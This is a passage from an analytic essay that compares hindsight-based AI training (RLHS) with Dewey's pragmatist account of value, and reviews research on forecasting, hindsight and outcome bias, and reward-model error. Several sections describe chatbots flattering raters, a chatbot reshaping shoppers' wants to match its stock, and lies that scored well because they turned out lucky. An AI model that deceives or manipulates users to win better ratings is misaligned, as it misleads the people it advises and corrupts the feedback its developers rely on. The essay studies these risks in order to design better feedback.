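The reply also avoids an endless regress. In a 1915 essay, which Anderson quotes, Dewey admitted that judgment eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear". Inquiry always needs some standards that nobody is questioning at the moment, but people can appraise those standards on another occasion. The woman with the stomach aches doesn't question her dislike of pain when she chooses an ice cream, though she might if she took up long-distance running.

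This reply does not answer Marcuse's deeper point, which is that counting every consequence does not settle how to value each one. People who enjoy cruelty can take full account of their victims' suffering and be pleased by it. Dewey could answer that the victims value these consequences too. Anderson reads him as holding that moral progress requires attention to the widest consequences for everyone, and that other people's claims are evidence whatever one wants. Fascism would then fail the sixth condition, because it silences many of the people whose lives it affects.

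A committed fascist, however, has no obvious reason to accept that everyone's valuation counts. Dewey's argument for including people is partly practical, since rulers who silence others don't find out what their policies do. Anderson points to free speech and elections, through which citizens inform officeholders of these effects and punish those who ignore them. This gives a well-meaning ruler a good reason to include people, but a ruler who doesn't care could learn of their suffering from informers and carry on. To condemn that ruler, Dewey has to rely on sympathy and a commitment to consider everyone. Experience may strengthen these, but his method doesn't compel anyone to adopt them.

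Dostie Proulx's interpretation leads to a similar conclusion. He sees Dewey as a forerunner of what the philosopher Sharon Street calls Humean constructivism. On this view, things are valuable only from the standpoint of someone who values them, and being rational does not commit a person to any particular moral conclusion. A Humean constructivist can therefore accept that a "coherent Caligula" is possible, meaning a tyrant whose cruel values don't contradict each other. If Dewey is a Humean constructivist, he can say that the tyrant fails by the standards of people who inquire together, but not that the tyrant must have reasoned badly.

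Dewey has a better answer about the opponents of fascism who cannot win. A defeat by force shows only which side was stronger, and there is evidence from other times and places about how people value freedom when they have it. But Dewey says in *Human Nature and Conduct* that a wish becomes an aim only when someone has worked out how to achieve it with the means available. By that standard, opponents who see no way to bring down a regime have only a wish, and Dewey's account gives them little help in deciding whether to risk their lives for it.

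## Does hindsight feedback put Dewey's account into practice?

With hindsight feedback, evaluators follow Dewey in judging advice by its consequences rather than by how pleasing it sounds. But a simulated purchase is not a test in Dewey's sense, and even feedback on a real purchase is a test only if somebody records what the buyer expected and lets the buyer reconsider what was worth wanting.

The table applies the six conditions reconstructed from Dewey's writings to each kind of feedback. The column on simulated outcomes describes RLHS as Liang and colleagues ran it.

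| Condition | Anticipated outcome | Simulated outcome (RLHS) | Realized outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone states a prediction | The rating only implies one | The purchase only implies one | Only if someone asks in advance |
| Someone acts on it | No | A simulated shopper does | Yes |
| Someone observes the consequences | No | The rater sees what the world model generates | The user sees what has happened so far |
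| Someone compares them with the prediction | No | Not during training | Only if a record of the prediction exists |
| The comparison can change the end | No | No, the requirement stays fixed | Yes, but a rating alone won't show it |
| The people concerned carry out the inquiry | Users do in part, contractors don't | A language model stands in for them | Users judge, but developers choose the questions |

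### Pleasing answers and satisfactory ones

Dewey attacked the theory that equates value with enjoyment. Ordinary RLHF resembles that theory because it counts every choice alike, whether the rater had checked the answer or merely felt flattered. An immediate rating shows that the answer was, in Dewey's terms, satisfying, while a rating given after the purchase is evidence of whether it was satisfactory.

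The human study by Liang and colleagues fits this reading well. Buyers gave the assistant trained on immediate feedback an average rating of 3.74 at first, but 2.65 once they learned whether their product met the requirement. This drop looks like the result of a failed prediction.

The spread of the ratings supports the same conclusion. By the earlier estimate, about 47 of the 100 people advised by this assistant bought something unsuitable. If those 47 were the only ones who lowered their ratings, they lowered them by about 2.3 points on average. That would raise the standard deviation from 0.94 to about 1.5, close to the 1.55 the study found. With the hindsight-trained assistant, the average rating and the spread both stayed almost the same.

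The buyers' decision to keep or return the product is arguably closer to what Dewey meant than either rating. In *The Construction of Good*, he wrote that judging a thing satisfactory involves "striving to perpetuate and to make secure" what one has, and a buyer who returns the television is no longer trying to do that.

However, the two ratings don't correspond exactly to Dewey's two words. A rater who checks an answer carefully is already appraising it, even if the appraisal is untested. A low rating given seconds after bad news may only express annoyance, which is as immediate a reaction as delight. The study also tested only one of the two predictions that Anderson finds in a value judgment. Buyers learned whether the television had 8K resolution, but nobody watched it to find out whether 8K was worth having.

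### Simulation as rehearsal

Nobody buys anything during RLHS training. This makes the method closer to Dewey's dramatic rehearsal than to acting and seeing the result.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates the pragmatists' view of testing in machine learning terms. Someone acts, observes how the environment responds, and uses the difference between prediction and observation to correct their model of the world. In RLHS, the observation comes from the world model itself, so there is no such difference to learn from. Suppose a catalogue lists 100 televisions as 8K, but five of them are really 4K. Purchases simulated from the catalogue would all succeed, while real purchases would leave five buyers disappointed, and their complaints could get the catalogue corrected.

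RLHS has an advantage over a shopper's own imagination because a developer can keep the sales pitch out of the rehearsal. Dewey saw rehearsal as preparation for a test, and Liang and colleagues ran one. They set out four hypotheses, such as that people would regret fewer purchases with the hindsight-trained assistant, and compared them with what participants in their human study did. Their judgment that hindsight training is better therefore went through something like Dewey's test, although the simulated shoppers' judgments did not.

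A defender of simulation could reply that Dewey never asked people to try everything afresh. According to Anderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey expected them to apply regularities confirmed by earlier trials to similar new situations. A cook who has made a hundred sauces can judge a new recipe by reading it. Similarly, a simulator trained on the results of past purchases would contain tested experience, so its predictions would be better than guesses.

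This is a strong reply, but it holds only for simulators that have learned from outcomes, are applied to cases resembling the old ones, and are corrected as new results come in. *The Construction of Good* calls past experiences "tools, not finalities". The world model in RLHS was a general language model. The text it had learned from includes many people's accounts of what happened to them, but is not a record of what followed from a chatbot's advice, and no real purchases were used to correct the model during training. The recommendation system described earlier comes closer to meeting the first condition, because its world model learned from customers' reviews.

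A developer could meet the third requirement by following up on a sample of real purchases. If the simulator predicted that 45 out of 50 buyers would be content and only 35 were, the developer would know that the prediction was too high and could look for the reason.

### What the buyer expected

Comparing a result with a prediction requires knowing what the prediction was. A preference pair shows only which answer the rater chose. RLHS collects that choice after the simulated outcome and keeps no record of what the shopper had expected.

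Suppose two shoppers both rate a chatbot 4 before buying a television and 2 afterward. One was certain that the television had 8K. The other thought the chances were even and bought it because the shop accepted returns. The first badly misjudged the chatbot, while the second took a reasonable gamble and lost. A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell which shopper the chatbot misled.

A drop in the rating also doesn't show what kind of prediction failed. The television may have lacked 8K, or it may have had 8K and still disappointed the buyer. This hardly matters in the human study, because the buyers received only one piece of news. Over a month of real use, a buyer might find that the screen is dim, the remote control is confusing and their partner dislikes the size, and a single rating would combine all three.

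### Correcting beliefs and changing ends

Liang and colleagues define the state of the world, the person's state of mind and the person's actions as changing from one step to the next, but they keep the person's preferences, θ, fixed. Hindsight corrects a shopper's belief about which television has 8K, and so helps the shopper choose better means, but with θ fixed it cannot capture the possibility that the shopper has stopped caring about 8K.

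RLHS shares this assumption with much of its field. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the dominant approach, under which an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. Defenders of this approach list the fact that preferences change among its unsolved problems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers took their view of human values from economics, mostly without saying so, and that this limits which values they can align a system with.

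Anderson's encyclopedia entry clarifies how RLHS differs from Dewey's account. She considers the current theory closest to Dewey's to be the one that defines a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed. Oracle hindsight applies this theory almost literally, since it gives the shopper all the facts without changing what the shopper wants.

Dewey disagreed with the informed-desire theory in two ways. He thought people should also appraise the desire itself, by asking whether they could approve of someone who had it. He also denied that anyone could ever be fully informed, because circumstances change and people think of new ways to live. The ideal rater in Theorem 1 sees the entire future and judges it by fixed preferences, so it fits the informed-desire theory much better than Dewey's account.

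In the usual picture, a person and an AI system produce a series of drafts and judge each by the initial target, G₀. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) offers a simple alternative model, in which the target at round t, Gₜ, can depend on everything that has happened so far, including how the person reacted to earlier drafts. According to the paper, the target does stay fixed in many tasks. Replacing a broken 8K television with another may be one of them.

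Some evidence suggests that people's goals change as they pursue them. *DuetUI* (2025) reports a small study in which all 12 participants stated their goals to an AI system in stages, starting from a basic motivation, and changed what they wanted as they saw results. However, they were designing interfaces for tasks, and people may revise a design more readily than a shopping list.

In the human study of RLHS, some people may also have judged products by more than their assigned requirement. With the hindsight-trained assistant, the average and spread of the utility scores imply that at most about 15% of buyers got an unsuitable product, but the regret rate was 23%. A few people therefore apparently returned a product that met the requirement. They may have disliked the price, or not wanted the assigned feature enough to keep the product.

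Still, developers have a good reason to hold wants fixed. If a chatbot's score tracked the shopper's changing wants, the chatbot could raise it by persuading people to want whatever was in stock. Holding the requirement fixed prevents this, but it also counts every change of mind as a mistake.

### Who learns from the result

A lactose-intolerant woman who tries a new ice cream learns something about what to eat. Training a model on hindsight feedback changes the model's weights instead. In RLHS, no person has tried anything, and even where real users supply the ratings, the next customer gets better advice without learning what earlier customers found out.

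This resembles what Dewey said about custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a society that stops eating a food after a disaster and keeps avoiding it long after everyone has forgotten why. A trained chatbot might likewise steer people away from a brand even though nobody can say which complaints led it to do so or whether the manufacturer has since fixed the fault.

People don't have to repeat every trial themselves. They benefit from doctors' experience without sharing it, and most of what anyone values comes partly from others. An article on technology and changing values, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, finds three meanings of "value" in Dewey: an immediate reaction, the result of a judgment, and a general standard that people carry over from earlier experience and use as a hypothesis in new situations. A reward model is a little like the third,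 since it applies past judgments to answers that no rater has seen. But a hypothesis has to remain open to correction, and a developer who fits a reward model once and never checks it against later outcomes is treating it as settled.

### Pragmatist proposals for AI alignment

A few authors have applied pragmatism to the training of AI systems. Papyshev (2025), in *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment*, comes closest to the idea of judging by consequences. He criticizes RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. He compares both to legal formalism, the view that judges should deduce the right verdict from fixed rules. He proposes that developers instead study cases in which AI systems have caused harm and derive principles from them. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had collected more than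 15,000 such incidents.

His example is a system that removes harmful posts from a website. Developers who start from a principle against harmful speech may build one that silences marginalized groups. On his approach, they would examine posts that the system wrongly removed or left up, look for recurring errors, and adjust the system to correct them.

Some of the criticism is mistaken. In Constitutional AI, the principles only guide the feedback used in training, and a trained model can still break them, contrary to Papyshev's claim that they are built in too firmly to be violated. RLHF is also less deductive than he suggests, because raters compare particular answers. It still usually fails Dewey's test, because raters tend to compare the answers before seeing what follows from them.

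Incident reports describe real consequences, which RLHS lacks, but they are a poor record of ordinary advice. Few people would report a minor disappointment, such as a bad television purchase, to an international database. A Deweyan inquiry would also need records of advice that worked, which a collection of failures can't provide.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address the revision of ends. They cite Dewey for the idea that goals emerge during action and change with its results, and they let a person's preferences, θₜ, vary over time along with the person's beliefs and the state of the world. One of their requirements is "reflective endorsement":

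D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, and θ_T is what the person wants at that point. D measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ in hindsight, and is high if a readily available alternative would have been better by their later preferences. The limit ε sets how much dissatisfaction is acceptable.

A person whom a chatbot has talked into new preferences might endorse them wholeheartedly. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline such as minimal intervention. They also require that the system not make people's factual errors worse. Their proposal is a sketch that leaves open how to measure the shift and choose the baseline. They concede that someone has to decide which changes in preference count as improvements, which is close to Marcuse's objection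 that consequences can't supply the standard for judging them.

Kanwal and Tran cite earlier work that classes RLHF among methods that favor "retrospective evaluations". The term can mislead readers interested in hindsight, because these evaluations come after the interaction but not necessarily after its consequences.

Other pragmatist writing on AI draws more on the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who gave up the search for a single true account of things. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that people should treat AI systems as persons in some respects if doing so proves useful. *Societal and technological progress* compares society to a patchwork quilt and rejects the assumption that human values would converge if everyone reasoned well. If it is right, hindsight would not make raters agree. Two communities could see the same consequences of the same advice and still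 judge it differently, and a single reward model would merge their judgments.

None of these works discusses feedback given before and after consequences, and no published work appears to have compared hindsight training with Dewey's conditions. The comparison in the table is therefore new, and Dewey specialists have not yet had a chance to dispute it.

### A fuller test of one purchase

A procedure that met more of the conditions would have five steps:

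1. Before acting, the buyer states the requirement, the reason for it, and how likely each hoped-for result is.
2. The buyer acts on the advice.
3. After using the product for long enough to judge it, the buyer notes what happened, including anything unexpected.
4. The buyer compares the results with the predictions, one at a time.
5. The buyer decides whether to keep, change or drop the requirement.

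The reason in the first step matters because the buyer can reconsider it in the last. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes methods that represent a person's values by a single score for each outcome, because the score shows that the person values something but not why. A buyer who says only "must have 8K" seems to want 8K for its own sake, but adding "so that films look sharper from my sofa" shows that 8K is a means to a sharper picture.

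Suppose the cheapest 8K television costs $1,400 and a similar 4K set costs $1,000. A buyer chooses the 8K set on a chatbot's advice. After a month, she plays the same film in both resolutions and can't tell them apart from where she sits.

| Prediction | Her probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set has 8K | 0.95 | True | 0.0025 |
| Films look sharper from the sofa than in 4K | 0.80 | False | 0.64 |
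| The difference is worth $400 | 0.70 | False | 0.49 |

The chatbot told her the truth and she was right to believe it, but she was mistaken about what 8K would do for her. The hindsight message in the human study would still have reported a complete success.

She may now replace her requirement with "as sharp as I can see from the sofa". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a formal reason to expect such rethinking to help. Someone might value "a premium television" at 6 without having considered what makes a set premium. On reflection, she values better contrast at 8 and higher resolution at 4. The average is still 6, but she can now choose the option worth 8. The paper proves that the expected gain from drawing finer distinctions is positive if she might learn something new and if her present valuation equals the one she expects, on average, to hold afterwards. The second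 condition would fail if she could foresee that a salesman would persuade her to value the set more highly. The effort of reconsidering must also be subtracted from the gain.

The revised requirement changes the chatbot's true utility score, which is the measure used in the RLHS experiments and in the next table. The $1,400 set now scores only 0.71, because a suitable set costs $1,000.

| Advice that leads to the purchase | Score by "must have 8K" | Score by "as sharp as I can see" |
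|---|---|---|
| Truthfully recommends the $1,400 set | 1 | 0.71 |
| Falsely says that the $1,000 set has 8K | −1 | 1 |
| Asks what the 8K is for, then truthfully recommends the $1,000 set | −1 | 1 |

The original and revised requirements both give the most helpful advice the same score as a lie. Under the revised one, that score is the highest, because the lie happened to save the buyer $400. A developer who let ends change and looked only at how content people were would reward deception that happened to turn out well. The record of predictions prevents this, since it shows that the buyer expected 8K and didn't get it. A developer could first reject answers that contained false claims and then rank the rest by the revised requirement, which would put the third answer first.

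Nobody appears to have tried this proposed procedure, and asking for predictions could affect what it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. A buyer who has to estimate the probability that they will enjoy 8K may start to doubt it and buy the cheaper set. Dewey would probably have welcomed that, but the buyers who take part would then no longer be typical of those who don't.

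The last step needs the most safeguards. If a shop's chatbot asked buyers of a 4K set whether they really needed 8K, the shop would have an obvious interest in the answer. Someone else should ask, after the buyer has used the television, and "yes, I still want 8K" should be as easy to give as any other answer.

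## Are judgments made after the event more accurate?

A month after buying a television that a chatbot recommended, a buyer can report what it is like to live with instead of guessing. But by then she may misremember what she expected, blame the chatbot for bad luck, or have talked herself into liking what she bought. Later judgments are usually better evidence of how things turned out, but they can be worse evidence of whether the advice was sound when the chatbot gave it.

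### Forecasting one's own feelings

The RLHS experiments mainly tested whether shoppers could foresee facts rather than their own feelings. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished decision utility, the weight people give an outcome when they choose, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. The two can differ when people misjudge how an outcome will feel.

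In a 1998 paper, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked people how happy they would be in general some time after a good or bad event. They compared these forecasts with reports from people who had lived through it. The table gives averages on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Event | Forecast happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Being in a new relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| A breakup in the past two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
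| Getting tenure in the past five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Being denied tenure in the past five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Preferred candidate won a month ago | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Preferred candidate lost a month ago | 4.07 | 5.33 |

People overestimated how long bad events would hurt, and their forecasts for good events were more accurate. Some of these comparisons used small samples, however, and only seven professors reported on a recent denial of tenure. In the studies of relationships and tenure, the forecasts and the reports came from different people, and those who most dread a breakup may be the ones who avoid it. The election study followed the same voters, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 a month later.

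Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people overlook their own ability to come to terms with bad news. Voters whose candidate lost the election for governor of Texas rated the winner, George Bush, at 2.93 out of 7 before the result and 3.60 a month afterward, although they had not expected their opinion of him to improve. Bush had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor cannot explain the change. The voters probably reported their later feelings accurately, but they were no better informed than before about how Bush would govern.

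Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the way researchers ask questions exaggerates the forecasting error. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may take "How happy will you be in general?" as a question about the loss. A month later, the researcher asks about happiness without mentioning the election, and the person reports how happy they are in general.

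Their meta-analysis of 84 studies, with 9,870 participants, supports this explanation. It gives errors in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers vary. When researchers waited and then asked how people felt in general, the earlier forecasts had been too extreme by 0.80 standard deviations. When they asked about the event itself as soon as it had happened, the average error was almost zero. The few studies that asked about the event after a delay found an average error of 0.37, which could be due to chance.

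Wilson and Gilbert disputed the meta-analysis in 2013, arguing that the bias was "alive and well". Levine, Lench and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they made the changes their critics wanted. Later research has not settled the matter. PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* describes a study of 477 students, co-written by Lench, in which overestimation was again common. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* reviews studies that found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts, and calls the findings inconsistent.

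A rating of a chatbot's advice concerns a specific event. If Levine and colleagues are right, a shopper who knows the facts may predict fairly well how satisfied she will be with a television, even if she overestimates how much happier it will make her in general. Mistaken beliefs about the facts would then be a stronger reason to delay the rating than mistaken forecasts of feelings, at least for purchases. The wording of a follow-up question also matters, because asking "How do you feel about the television?" and asking "How are you these days?" can lead to quite different conclusions about the same purchase.

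### Hindsight bias

Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the first experiments. Students read a short account of a little-known event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who read only the account of the war gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those whose account ended with a sentence saying that Britain had won gave it 57%.

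In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who read that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than students who were not told what had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the reported outcome was false in 18 of the comparisons. In another experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the difference was still 9.2 points.

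People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, when students believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A developer who asks buyers after a month what they had expected will get similarly distorted answers, which is another reason to record their predictions before they act.

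Some of the change in people's estimates may be reasonable. Fischhoff points out that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars should expect them to win more often after hearing of another victory. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 finding by Groß and colleagues that hindsight bias accompanied better estimates for new cases. So people may learn something useful from an outcome while misremembering what they used to think.

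Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not.

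The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. With an effect of that size, if a person who knows the outcome were randomly paired with one who doesn't, the person who knows would give it the higher probability about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

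Guilbault and colleagues also found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it. A buyer whose television breaks after a year may feel that the chatbot should have predicted it. If enough buyers reacted that way, a chatbot trained on their feedback could learn to list every conceivable fault.

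### When a bad result means bad advice

Even people who know the exact odds judge a decision more harshly if it turns out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Nearly all of the students asked said the outcome should not count.

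Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even among the 44 who thought it shouldn't, ratings were 0.75 points higher after a success.

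Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning the outcome. The results therefore don't show whether success makes a decision look better than it was, failure makes it look worse, or both.

Baron and Hershey also tested the effect of outcomes that people could have had but didn't. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Forty students rated his decision from −30 to 30:

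| His choice | What he learned | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

This may also affect oracle hindsight, the version of RLHS that shows the rater what the rejected options would have led to. Seeing those results would expose the false claim in the dishwasher example, but when the results depend on chance, the rater may penalize good advice because an alternative happened to do better.

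An outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew something that the judge doesn't. Baron and Hershey give the example of a judge who knows only that a space shuttle was lost, and who can reasonably suspect that someone made a bad decision. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators.

The chatbot in the RLHS shop fits this description because it had seen the catalogue and the shopper hadn't. If the television turned out to lack 8K, that was good evidence that the chatbot had made a false claim. But if a chatbot honestly tells a user that an investment has a 30% chance of losing money, a loss alone is very little evidence about the quality of the advice, because the user already knew the odds.

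### What people remember

Ratings given after a month also depend on memory. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers endured the same 60 seconds and then 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, although it involved more pain overall.

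Kahneman and colleagues explained such choices with the peak-end rule, according to which people remember an experience by roughly averaging its most intense moment and its end. Suppose someone's discomfort is 8 out of 10 for a minute and then 6 for another half minute. The extra half minute adds to the total discomfort but lowers the average of peak and end from 8 to 7.

This creates a problem for the theory behind RLHS. The hindsight value defined by Liang and colleagues adds up the rewards from every step, so an extra half minute of discomfort must lower it. A person rating from memory may instead rate the longer experience higher. A student might give a dull course a good rating because the last week was enjoyable. Theorem 1 assumes that a rater's choices follow the sum, but real raters' choices may not, even if they have seen everything.

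Later evidence makes this less worrying. In 2022, Alaybek and colleagues combined many studies of the peak-end rule and confirmed that peaks and endings predict people's later ratings well, but they found that the plain average of all the moments predicts them about equally well. Levine and colleagues mention evidence that people ignore duration partly because they interpret a request for an overall rating as a question about the typical moment, so a more precise question might remove some of the error.

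People may also defend what they chose. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and then rate them again. They tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that ratings can shift this way even if preferences don't change, because the choice reveals a preference that the first rating measured imprecisely. Experiments that correct for this problem still tend to find that choosing affects preferences.

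In the RLHS human study, this tendency was too weak to stop buyers from lowering their ratings after a bad purchase. But the buyers had spent no money of their own and had nothing to justify to a partner. Someone who has changed careers on a chatbot's advice has much more reason to decide that the advice was right. Sharma and colleagues studied users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. These users mostly still approved of the conversations afterward, which may be a real example of this tendency.

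### Patients and the public

Health economists have argued for decades about whether to trust people who imagine an outcome or people who live with it. They compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by a weight for quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. They often find the weight by asking people how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years with a condition. If someone answers eight, the condition's weight is 0.8.

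Patients often give their own condition a higher weight than the public does. Boyd and colleagues found this in a 1990 study of colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. People without a colostomy gave life with one a weight of about 0.80, while patients who had one gave it about 0.92. Sackett and Torrance found a similar gap for kidney dialysis in 1978, with weights of about 0.39 from the public and 0.56 from patients.

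The difference can decide whether a treatment looks worth its price. Suppose that an operation costs $30,000 and spares someone ten years with a colostomy:

| Whose weight | Gain from ten years without a colostomy | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Public (0.80) | 2.0 QALYs | $15,000 |
| Patients (0.92) | 0.8 QALYs | $37,500 |

Using patients' higher ratings lowers the estimated value of preventing their condition but raises the estimated value of extending their lives. Ten more years with a colostomy count as 9.2 QALYs under the patients' rating and 8.0 under the public's.

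Health bodies disagree about whose weights to use. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses the public's, while Sweden's agency for drug subsidies, TLV, has preferred those of people with the condition. Supporters of the public's weights say that taxpayers pay for the treatments and that anyone might need them. They also worry that if patients' weights were used, people who have adapted well to a disability could seem to gain little from a cure. Supporters of patients' weights reply that healthy people picture the loss and overlook how much of life goes on as before.

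Much of the dispute is about what adaptation is. Some adaptation really improves patients' lives, as when they learn to manage the equipment and find new things to enjoy. But patients may also lower their standards, or compare themselves with sicker people and give a 6 to a life they would once have rated a 4. A higher rating could come from any of these changes.

Experience doesn't resolve the question either. In 2006, Smith and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed gave the condition lower weights than current patients did, about as low as the public's. These former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but they were judging life with one from memory. In a later study, Smith and colleagues found that people waiting for a kidney transplant overestimated how much it would improve their lives. After the transplant, the patients remembered their earlier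 lives as worse than they had reported at the time.

Developers who collect feedback on realized outcomes will face the same choice. If people get used to a disappointing career move, they may rate the same advice higher after five years than after five months. Neither rating is simply the correct one. An AI system could also have changed the person giving the rating, a problem health economists seldom face.

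### How luck misleads a reward model

Suppose that a chatbot can give either of two pieces of advice. Answer A always leads to a utility of 0.6. Answer B leads to 0.65 with probability 0.7 and to −1 otherwise, so its average is:

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.155

A is much better on average. But a rater who sees one outcome of each, and always prefers the better outcome, will choose B 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that percentage into a gap between the two scores:

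r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

A reward model given only the answers will therefore score B about 0.85 points higher, and training will make B more common. This happens even though each rater has judged the outcomes correctly, with perfect memory and no hindsight bias. The error arises because a choice records which outcome was better but not by how much, so a win for B by 0.05 counts as much as a loss by 1.6.

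More comparisons make this worse, whereas averaging numerical scores for the outcomes soon corrects it:

| Outcomes seen of each answer | Chance that most comparisons favor B | Chance that B has the higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 17% |
| 11 | 92% | 2% |

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analyzed this kind of problem in work presented in 2024. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their examples include raters who differ from one another and raters who judge by different criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In the case of A and B, the hidden context is luck.

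They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose developers add an answer C that always yields 0. A beats B 30% of the time and C every time, an average of 65%. B beats both A and C 70% of the time, so it still ranks first. If developers also add an answer D that always yields 0.2, A's average rises to 77% and B's stays at 70%, so A ranks first even though neither A nor B has changed.

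Raters who are less exact can also prevent the mistake. With β = 2, as in the earlier examples, a rater hardly notices B's advantage of 0.05 but nearly always notices its loss of 1.6:

P(B ≻ A) = 0.7 × 0.525 + 0.3 × 0.039 ≈ 0.38

This rater prefers A 62% of the time. A rater would prefer B more than half the time only if β were above about 18, which would mean reliably detecting tiny differences. If B's good result were worth 1 instead of 0.65, its average would be 0.4, still below A's, but a rater with a β of 3 would prefer B 54% of the time. Luck is therefore most dangerous when risky advice usually brings a clear benefit, as with a speculative investment in a good year.

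Luck played little part in the RLHS shop, because the catalogue fixed what each purchase would bring. It would matter more in choices about courses, careers or health. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that developers estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number, so that they can identify answers on which judgments vary and treat them cautiously. Developers can also score the outcomes numerically and average the scores, as CollabLLM already does with its simulated conversations.

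### Which errors more data would remove

Collecting more ratings removes errors that lead some people to rate too high and others too low. For example, one buyer's bad mood tends to cancel out another's good mood. But collecting more ratings doesn't remove errors that most raters share.

| Source of error | Effect of more data | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Moods and careless ratings | Shrinks | More raters |
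| Luck, when developers average numerical scores | Shrinks | More outcomes for each kind of advice |
| Luck, when raters choose between single outcomes | Remains | Numerical scores |
| Hindsight bias | Remains | Predictions recorded in advance |
| Memory for peaks and endings | Remains | Short ratings during use |
| Adaptation and defense of one's choices | Remains | Ratings at several times, and facts that others can check |

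Outcome bias is unfair to a doctor judged by one patient's death, but a developer doesn't need every rating to be fair. If raters mark advice up when it turns out well and down when it turns out badly, in proportion to the result, the average over many similar cases reflects how well the advice works. Baron and Hershey make a related point about a deck of cards: someone who doesn't know how many are red learns little from one draw but can learn more from several. With advice on changing careers, users' situations may differ too much for ratings to be averaged this way.

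### Judging advice by what was knowable

Developers could instead ask raters whether the advice was good given what was knowable at the time. For A and B, a rater who knows the odds would compare 0.6 with 0.155 and choose A, whatever happened afterward. That would remove the effect of luck even from a single comparison.

Hindsight bias would still distort the rater's idea of the odds. The next table assumes that a known result seems 10.8 percentage points more likely than it was, the average in Fischhoff's first experiment:

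| What happened after answer B | Chance of success, as the rater judges it | Average utility of B, as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|
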